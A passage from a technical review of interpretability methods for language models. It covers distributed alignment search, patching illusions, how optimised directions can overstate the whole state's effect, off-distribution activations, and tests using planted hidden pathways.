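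The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, while patching the whole MLP activation or only the connected part had little effect. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to produce one known answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on new ones. The objection doesn't affect the link with editing in the same way, because ROME also calculates a separate edit for each fact.

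Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, and their results largely agreed with the original. A trained direction had an accuracy of about 11% in the residual stream before layer 8, 48% in the layer's attention output, 4% in its MLP and 69% in the residual stream after the layer, so most of the position information entered through the layer's attention heads. No single head was enough, but leaving out 8.6 or 8.10, two of the published S-inhibition heads, caused the largest drops. Both groups conclude that the model hardly uses the layer-8 MLP to carry the position signal, but they disagree about whether the direction trained in that MLP shows a danger of DAS or only an unsuccessful search.

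### What rotating the toy network changes

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty that supports part of the reply. The three-unit network computes the same function if we describe its hidden layer with rotated axes. With the right rotation, the good and illusory directions exchange roles:

| New axis | Value for input x | Weight in the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 | x |
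| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |

In the new description, the formerly illusory direction carries the whole signal, the second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The original third unit, (0, 0, 1), is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes, the combination that produces an illusion. Nothing about the network's behaviour makes one description more correct than the other.

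Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different rotation, in which the three new units contribute x, −x and x to the output. The network then seems to copy its input twice and cancel one copy. Patching the first unit from 1 to 3 gives an output of 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. They argue that the network has several equally valid high-level descriptions, and that the patch reveals one of them.

The toy network therefore can't show that a direction is illusory without some reason to prefer the original units. For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues give such a reason by treating components as meaningful units. An equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. They argue that this would obscure a useful distinction, since attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different kinds of work. The rotation shows that their case depends on this judgement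 about which explanations are simpler and more useful.

The layer-8 MLP could itself contain two position signals that always cancel, and the patch could change only one of them. Components sometimes work against each other, as the negative name movers do. But the derivation suggests that almost any MLP layer in a similar place would contain such a pair, and Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger effect with random weights. They consider it unlikely that all these layers take part in the task.

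Whatever terminology one uses, the random-weights result shows that a patch can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about the task. Success alone therefore can't show that training gave the layer a role in the task. Wu and colleagues could still call the result latent structure, but that structure would lie largely in the residual stream and the later heads.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and confirming which components write to a direction and which read from it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation and divides activations into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than trying to maximise the effect of a patch. The paper argues that this should avoid the misleading mixtures, because the subspaces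 in Makelov and colleagues' example depend strongly on each other.

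## Do optimised directions overstate what the network does?

The trained direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful had a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it.

Two other studies also found that directions trained with distributed alignment search (DAS) could score higher than replacing the whole state. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) trained a direction for whether a film review is positive. It scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b, on a scale where replacing the whole state scores 100%. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared ways of finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks, and DAS typically scored two to three times as high as replacing the whole state.

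Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that when a direction found by DAS has a larger effect than the whole state, the excess comes largely from the training objective. DAS rewards a direction for making the wanted answer more probable, and the reward keeps growing even after the direction's effect exceeds the whole state's. Researchers, however, usually take a larger effect as better evidence that a direction carries the information.

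### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the difference between the state in the other run and the state in the current run, and let w be the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each number in the state. For small changes, adding a vector v to the state changes the output by w·v. Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds (d·Δ) d, so its effect is

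(w·d)(d·Δ)

Suppose we split the state into perpendicular directions and patch each one separately. The changes from these patches sum to Δ, so their effects sum to w·Δ. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign. This holds however the directions were chosen, but only to first order, since it ignores any curvature in the later computation.

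Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the other prompt changes the state by (3, −1).

| What the experimenter patches | Vector added to the state | Effect | Effect of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (3, −1) | 2 | – |
| First coordinate | (3, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Second coordinate | (0, −1) | −1 | 3 |
| Direction of the change, (0.95, −0.32) | (3, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Direction of the gradient, (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
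| Direction halfway between those two, (0.97, 0.23) | (2.62, 0.62) | 3.24 | −1.24 |

The first coordinate's effect is larger than the total because the second coordinate has the opposite effect. A real network could contain this kind of opposition, as with the negative name movers. But the last patch raises the second coordinate by 0.62, while switching the prompt lowers it by 1, so part of the patch's effect comes from moving that coordinate in the opposite direction from the prompt switch.

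Patching a single direction can have an effect of at most 3.24. The maximum is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), which here is ½(2 + √20), and the direction halfway between the gradient w and the change Δ reaches it. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state, so the possible excess grows as the angle widens. At a right angle, patching the whole state has no effect but patching the halfway direction still does, as in the dormant-pathway illusion.

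In real models, on tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in the final state before the logits. An angle that large would let one direction reach about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

### Changing only the objective

The final residual stream state at the last token is a good place to test the theory, because everything that affects the answer passes through it. Replacing all of it has exactly the same effect as switching the entire prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect.

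They trained single directions there on 90 tasks in fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters, giving 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. When they used cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, patching the trained direction had a larger effect than the total effect in 1,103 of these combinations. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. They then retrained from the same starting directions to minimise the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect. Patching these new directions typically had an effect within 3% of the total effect.

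That result follows partly from the second loss, which targets the total effect. But it shows that directions with an effect of the right size were usually available, and that cross-entropy training found directions whose effects were too large. It doesn't show that the second set of directions represents the information any better.

One objection is that the prompts may differ in a second way that works against the right answer, as the second coordinate does in the example. DAS would then have a larger effect than patching the whole state because it had isolated the intended signal. CausalGym's prompts on verb agreement do change the noun as well as its number, for instance from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number, and the excess was about the same size. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the change of noun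 as the explanation for the excess, although the plural form could still carry some other feature that opposes the right answer.

New test prompts did not reliably remove the excess either. On IOI prompts with two names, DAS exceeded the total effect on unseen templates in all thirteen models that Tanyel and Ayvaz counted. Testing on new prompts filters out the part of a direction that is fitted to particular names, but not an excess common to every prompt. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction, or when a direction trained on film reviews was tested on another kind of text. The median effect of DAS fell to 0.45 of the total effect in the first case and 0.83 in the second.

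Interchange accuracy can miss the overshoot because it measures only whether the patched model prefers the wanted answer. In 317 of the 1,103 combinations where DAS overshot, DAS and whole-state patching both had perfect accuracy.

### Effects where the whole state has none

Patching the whole state at one location inside the network (one part of the sentence at one layer) produces only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure that part separately. They mapped 78 tasks in six models of up to about a billion parameters. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the change of prompt could reach, typically by 14% of the total effect. It did so at 94–97% of these locations on grammatical tasks and at 53–81% on facts, IOI and sentiment.

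In one example, the prompt for Qwen2.5-0.5B was "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the patches came from a negative review. At "cherished" in layer 10, replacing the whole state produced 9% of the total effect, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%.

At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Some information matters only in combination, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each of these locations together with one other part of the sentence, and still found no effect. This is informative because the upper bound on the whole state's effect was typically 0.1% of the total effect. The effects of DAS at these locations were also mostly small, with a median of 4%. Patching in pairs would miss information that matters only when three or more parts of the sentence change together.

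Much of the excess comes through attention. A head uses the state at each earlier position to compute a score, which determines how much the head reads from that position. If a is the gradient of a score with respect to the state, patching the whole state changes the score by a·Δ, and patching along d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ). As before, when a and Δ are at right angles, patching the whole state leaves the score unchanged, but patching along the direction halfway between them raises it by ½|a||Δ|.

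The softmax can turn this into a large effect. If a position receives 1% of a head's attention, raising its score by 4.6 increases its share to about half. A later position can then receive information from a position to which it normally gives almost no attention.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by holding all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. At "cherished", the effect of DAS fell from 86% of the total effect to 9%. Across all locations, freezing the weights removed 58% of the summed excess but only about 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 locations where patching the whole state had no clear effect, it removed 75% of the DAS effect. No attention layer follows the final state, so the excess there comes from the geometry alone.

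The formula for the scores is less well supported than the freezing result. The formula describes only the first heads to read a location, and in the film review example, attention rose mainly in later layers. It was also no better at predicting where attention would matter than simple measures such as the size of the change in the state.

### Directions found without optimising an effect

Experimenters can also compute a direction without optimising it for its effect on the output. One option is the difference of means, which is the average state on one kind of prompt minus the average on the other. Another is the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. The theory predicts that patching along either direction has the same effect as patching the whole state when every prompt pair has the same output gradient and changes the state along the same line, as in the table's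 example.

Measurements inside the network matched the predictions well. Summed over all locations outside IOI, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect, even though that direction was found without training. The excess therefore depends on which direction the experimenter patches, and the objective matters because it steers the search towards directions that produce an excess.

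Whether the trained directions overshot depended on the target of the squared-error loss. When Tanyel and Ayvaz aimed it at the total effect, as they had done in the final state, the directions still had a larger effect than the whole state at most locations, because one location produces only part of the total. When they aimed it at the effect of the whole state at that location, the directions came close to matching that effect.

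### Re-reading CausalGym's ranking

CausalGym tests whether a method can find a direction that controls a grammatical choice. In one task, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", while the same sentence beginning with "The" takes "some". Arora and colleagues fitted each direction on 400 pairs, patched it on 100 others, and measured the change in the log odds between the two continuations. They took each method's result at its best location in every layer and averaged these results over layers.

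They also ran a control in which the two answers were the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". A method that scores well on this control can force the model to produce outputs unrelated to the input. The table gives their averages for Pythia-1b.

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Score | Advantage over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | trains it on the output after patching | 10.74 | 3.34 |
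| Linear probe | trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | subtracts one average from the other | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | joins the centres of two clusters, without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component | takes the direction of greatest variation, without labels | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant | corrects the difference of means for correlations | 0.29 | 0.36 |
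| Random direction | draws it at random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS scored almost three times as high as the probe, but its advantage over the control was smaller. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's lead comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. They also found that DAS produced effects in a newly initialised model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those of whole-state patching, which the benchmark also reports. They found that CausalGym's code had swapped the two sentences' token positions, which affected the 19 of 29 tasks where those positions differ. They corrected the code and re-ran those tasks on the five smallest models. The score for difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00. The two methods that don't use labels stayed low, at 0.12–0.36.

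DAS still beat every other method on all 19 tasks, scoring 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as replacing the whole state. Its lead was almost entirely excess, and little of it came from finding better locations. In maps that Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt for six models, replacing the whole state had about as large an effect at DAS's best locations as at the whole state's own best locations. The corrected ranking therefore supports the probe and the difference of means more than the original ranking did, since each uses a single direction to recover nearly all of the whole state's effect.

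The re-analysis gave more support to CausalGym's account of where information travels. In the task with "any", Arora and colleagues had traced the negation in Pythia-1b from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching had its largest effects along the same path. DAS also showed an effect of 110–140% of the total at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching gave at most 6%. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97% of this extra effect, so someone who saw only the DAS map could have concluded that the first word matters through more layers than it does.

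### The sentiment direction at 109.8%

Tigges and colleagues compared DAS with four other methods on short, templated film reviews. In Pythia-1.4b, the difference of means scored 73.9%, logistic regression 71.1%, k-means 67.2% and the first principal component 62.7%. The code patched each direction at every token position in a layer, so replacing the whole state would have scored exactly 100%.

The published score of 109.8% is weak evidence that the true value exceeds 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the original code from three starting points and got 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0% to 137.4%. The test had only 22 to 28 prompts per model, and the published score was the best of all the layers. The band accounts for this choice of layer. Across seven models, the re-run scores ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%. The band was below 100% for one model and included 100% for the other six. Pythia-410m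 scored 198.8%, and its band included 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts.

The code also trained the direction by patching it only at the adjective, but the test patched it at all positions together. Training never optimised the direction for the effect that the test measured, so this case fits the theory less directly than the thousands of comparisons in which DAS trained and tested a direction at the same place.

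### Why optimise at all?

The difference of means needs labels that sort the prompts into two groups with different answers. IOI prompts don't sort this way, since sentences with the same name order can have different answers, so Tanyel and Ayvaz left IOI out of their comparison. DAS doesn't need such groups, and Geiger and colleagues showed that it can find variables that a search over individual neurons misses.

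Some variables also need more than one direction. On IOI with twenty names, a single DAS direction produced 15–23% of the total effect, and no single direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz found reached 100%. With sixteen directions, DAS again exceeded the total effect, producing 113–160% of it in every model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to learn how many dimensions a variable needs, which researchers previously had to search for by hand.

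In the sentiment study, Tigges and colleagues fitted directions on a simple template and tested them on real sentences from film reviews. DAS shifted the logit difference by 47.0%, compared with 30.8% for the best of the simpler methods, and reversed the model's judgement in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17.4%. The directions therefore captured something general about sentiment. But DAS is optimised to produce large effects, which can also raise its score on new sentences, so the gap doesn't establish that DAS located the model's own representation more accurately.

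### What happens when the search is unrestricted

DAS can only rotate the state before choosing which coordinates to patch. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible change of coordinates, which it calls an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without further restrictions on this map, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it.

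The proof depends mainly on two assumptions. Different inputs must always produce different states, so that the map can work out exactly which input the network received. Every possible answer must also have some state that produces it, so that the map can write in whatever state gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map can then do the computation itself. (The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.)

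The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map and a one-variable algorithm for IOI that records the order of the names. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised Pythia models of all four sizes tested. In Geiger and colleagues' task with two pairs of objects, the relevant information had seemed harder to reach in the third layer of a small network when the maps were rotations. More flexible maps removed this pattern, so the apparent location of the information depended on the kind of map.

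The maps worked on new prompts with familiar names but failed on names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will generalise.

Restricting the map to rotations helps too. In Pythia-410m, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for linear representations but say they can't justify that formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that even a linear map may partly learn the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz's result is another reason not to rely on linearity alone, because it shows that a single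 direction can have a larger effect than the whole state.

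## How can one tell whether an unnatural activation misled the experiment?

Researchers usually patch a model to learn what it does on ordinary text. If a patch creates an internal state that no ordinary text produces, called an off-distribution activation, the output may show only how the model behaves in that state. Gaussian noise seems to have created such a state in the name movers, and patching a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions does so by construction.

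### Real values in combinations that never occur

Patches from real prompts can also create off-distribution activations. Suppose two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, so natural activations lie on a diagonal through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Patching only the first number from (3, 3) into (1, 1) gives (3, 1), which is well off the diagonal even though both values come from real prompts.

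Grant and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for almost any arrangement of natural activations, patching numbers from one into another can produce an unnatural activation. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, for example, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every such patch.

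An average activation can also be unnatural. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop when it answers questions such as which day is four days after Monday. Moving an activation in a straight line between two days took it through the inside of the loop, and the model's probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Mean ablation over all seven days would put the activation near the middle of the loop.

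Replacing a whole activation avoids a mismatch within that activation, but the rest of the model still holds activations from the other prompt. The interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured come from such mixed states.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods moved activations from natural ones in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One added the difference between two average activations. Another replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few learned features. The third was Boundless DAS, the version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to patch. In all three cases, the changed activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

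Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found the same for sparse autoencoders using another measure, the Fréchet distance. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between reconstructions and real activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence has no effect on later computation. For example, if the next layer computes x − y and 2x − 2y, adding 1 to both x and y changes neither result. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call divergence pernicious when it can mislead the researcher, for instance by activating a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention.

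They illustrate this with a network that has four inputs and three hidden units. Each hidden unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is high enough, and the network answers "A" if the hidden units' outputs sum to more than zero. The patch adds the average class A activation minus the average class B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Case | Activation | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
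| Class A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A", so we can't tell them apart by their scores alone. The first works only through the third hidden unit, which is zero for every natural input, while the second works through a unit that class A also uses.

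As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations. The score then falls to zero, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But this check can't distinguish the two patches, because it moves both to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). That point is the average of the class A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A either.

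A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", which becomes more likely as a separate context value rises. The context value must exceed 1.25 before the unpatched network answers "C", but 0.75 is enough after the first patch in the table. An experimenter who tested only low context values would see the expected answer "A" and miss the side effect.

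Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues contrast finding *a* pathway that does something with finding *the* pathway that does it. Activating a hidden pathway undermines a claim to have found *the* pathway, but not necessarily a claim to have found *a* pathway. Similarly, the change to x and y above affects a claim about what one weight contributes to the layer's output, but not a claim about the output itself.

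### Training patches to look natural

Grant and colleagues address unnatural activations by adding a penalty to DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations from inputs that already have the values the patched activation should encode, then penalise the distance between the patched activation and this average.

In the Boundless DAS experiment, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty applied only to the directions that DAS patches reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained with this version also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, higher divergence was correlated with lower accuracy.

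The penalty requires natural examples with the right combination of values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate these for the language model. It also reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. The researchers warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they leave open how to tell harmless divergence from pernicious divergence.

Luo and colleagues instead correct an activation after changing it, by adding noise and then removing it with a generative model trained on a billion natural activations. This correction made steered text more fluent for the same strength of effect. But like the original penalty, it is based on how natural an activation looks where the experimenter intervened, which may not reveal the activation's later effects.

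### Planting pathways to know the right answer

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether any measurement could identify pernicious cases. In an ordinary model nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so they added hidden pathways to four models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

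Each planted unit reads the input to a later MLP layer along one direction. It activates only when the value exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt by a small margin, so it doesn't affect the model's behaviour on those prompts. A patch that pushes the value past this threshold activates the unit, which then changes the scores of the answers or of a random token. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

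- *Silent:* new units write directly to the output.
- *Hijack:* the planted units drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed:* they drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range:* they drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran every intervention with the planted pathways both on and off. If a patch produced the wanted answer only with the pathways on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. The interventions included whole-state patches, differences of means at various strengths, and several forms of DAS, all applied to the residual stream. The study covered 928 configurations, some without planted pathways, and 1,405,500 interventions.

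### Distance from natural activations is a poor guide

Liu and Chen first tried to detect wrong-mechanism successes by measuring how far each patched activation was from the nearest natural one. Their detection score is the probability that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all models, tasks and versions, the score ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

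Most scores were below 0.5, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. This pattern may depend on their mix of interventions, which included differences of means at up to five times their normal strength.

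Distance was somewhat informative when the analysis included failed interventions, scoring 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying cases where the pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the chosen answer. But researchers mostly draw conclusions from successful patches, where distance was least useful.

More elaborate measures at the same location were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. Grant and colleagues had also proposed adding the unnatural part of a patched activation to other natural activations and checking whether the output changes. This test scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

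*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, labels a patch pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2 and its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. Successful patches will nearly always meet the second condition, so the label depends mainly on distance. The threshold of 2 is very low if the library applies the formula to a full activation, because the typical distance of a natural activation is the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 28 for 768 dimensions.

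### Clamping what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the computation after the patch:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron separately for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Apply the patch, and note the model's answer and the logit difference.
3. Apply the patch again, but clamp the later neurons: if one leaves its range for that answer, set it to the nearest limit. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped output of earlier ones.
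4. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, and divide this by the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

Suppose the natural median is 4 and a patch produces a logit difference of 5. If clamping reduces the difference to −1, the drop divided by the median is 6 / 4 = 1.5, so the decision depended on unnatural activity. If clamping leaves it at 4.8, the result is 0.05 and the unnatural activity hardly mattered. A change that later layers ignore gives zero.

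The table shows the range of detection scores across models. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons outside their natural range. The last column shows results for a version that also moves each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping it.

| Pathway and task | Nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
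|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, "he" or "she" | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Visible, "is" or "are" | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| In-range, "he" or "she" | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| In-range, "is" or "are" | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

The visible pathways score high partly because of how the test is designed. The correct label comes from switching off the pathway, and clamping a silent unit does almost the same thing because it sets the unit to zero. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible pathways as a sanity check.

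The in-range pathways are the harder test. Clamping often fails on them because no single neuron leaves its range. Adding the projection step helped in both Pythia models, but on the pronoun task the score was only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. Individual scores are somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

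### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways. On the pronoun task, the pathways supplied most of the preference for the chosen answer in 81–100% of DAS's successes. On the task of choosing "is" or "are", they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2, 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, about 46% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low figure for GPT-2 to a strong natural signal for this task.

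They also trained a restricted form of DAS that couldn't use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions of greatest variation. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, and the planted pathways supplied most of the preference in 76–100% of these successes. A search can therefore appear successful even when it excludes the model's own signal.

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen then penalised DAS for unnatural activity in later layers, rather than at the patched location, as Grant and colleagues had. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could usually find a direction that worked through the model's own computation. With restricted DAS, however, 92–100% of the successes that remained under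 the penalty still relied mainly on the pathways.

### How common is the problem in unmodified models?

The planted pathways show what can go wrong. To estimate how often it does, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models, adding IOI as a third task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They then measured the share of successful patches with a result above 1. For whole-state patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS, that share was at most 0.8% for every model and task.

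Restricted DAS gave different results in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, when it excluded the ordinary DAS direction and only one direction of greatest variation, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes had a result above 1. The most likely explanation is that the model's genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on "is" or "are" had results above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of these came from patches at the last token that pushed normally active neurons outside their range.

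Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases "candidates" because they have no ground truth for an unmodified model. Clamping can also overstate how much a decision depends on unnatural activity, since later components may react to the clamping itself.

The low rates elsewhere cover only the kinds of failure the test can detect. When Liu and Chen ran the same test on models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that did so through in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second MLP layer in the two largest models. It can't clamp an unnatural attention pattern, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that much of the excess effect of DAS comes through attention.

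Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had found more faithful directions there and expected misleading ones mainly inside MLP layers, so Liu and Chen's results provide little evidence about how common misleading directions are.

### Checking the size of a change and its consequences

A simpler check compares the size of an intervention with the change that natural inputs produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applied this check to function vectors. A function vector averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples of a task. Researchers add it to the residual stream to make a model do the task when the examples in the prompt are scrambled.

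Shih and colleagues tested steering vectors that were 77 times as large as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. The vectors produced 54% of the effect of copying in the natural activations at the steered layer and every later one in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. At natural size the vectors did little, and copying in the natural activation at the steered layer alone produced less than 2% of the effect. Steering therefore worked without recreating the natural activation, though this doesn't show that it used a hidden pathway. They tested one task per model and chose settings where steering worked well, so the result isn't an estimate of how often this happens.

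They also describe a stricter test, which checks whether the model then uses the changed value correctly. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed a model's internal value for part of the current state, without changing the text. If the model uses the new value as its state, it should apply the next move to that value. One Qwen model did so on 80% of test items under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for similar edits along random directions.

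When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. An intervention that only pushed the model towards a fixed answer would fail this test, even if every neuron stayed within its natural range. But the test requires a known rule for what the model should do with the changed value, and Shih and colleagues had no such rule for the translation and verb-tense tasks they used to test function vectors.

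## Do two different circuits for one task mean two different mechanisms?

Searches for the circuit behind a task often return different sets of edges, even if every patch works through the model's own computation. The model might do the task in several ways, or the searches might have found different parts of a single computation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) separates two parts of an explanation, where in the network a computation happens and what algorithm it follows. A circuit is a list of components and edges, so it shows only where the computation happens.

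### A network small enough to check exhaustively

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in more than one way, for instance as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough that they could run every possible circuit with everything else removed.

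Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time. For each one, the researchers looked for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements.

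The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The median fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, which suggests that more complex tasks allow fewer interpretations. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it rules out few explanations, and we can't apply these counts to language models. But they do show that finding a circuit that perfectly reproduces a network's behaviour isn't always enough to identify the algorithm the network uses.

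### How much circuits vary in language models

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

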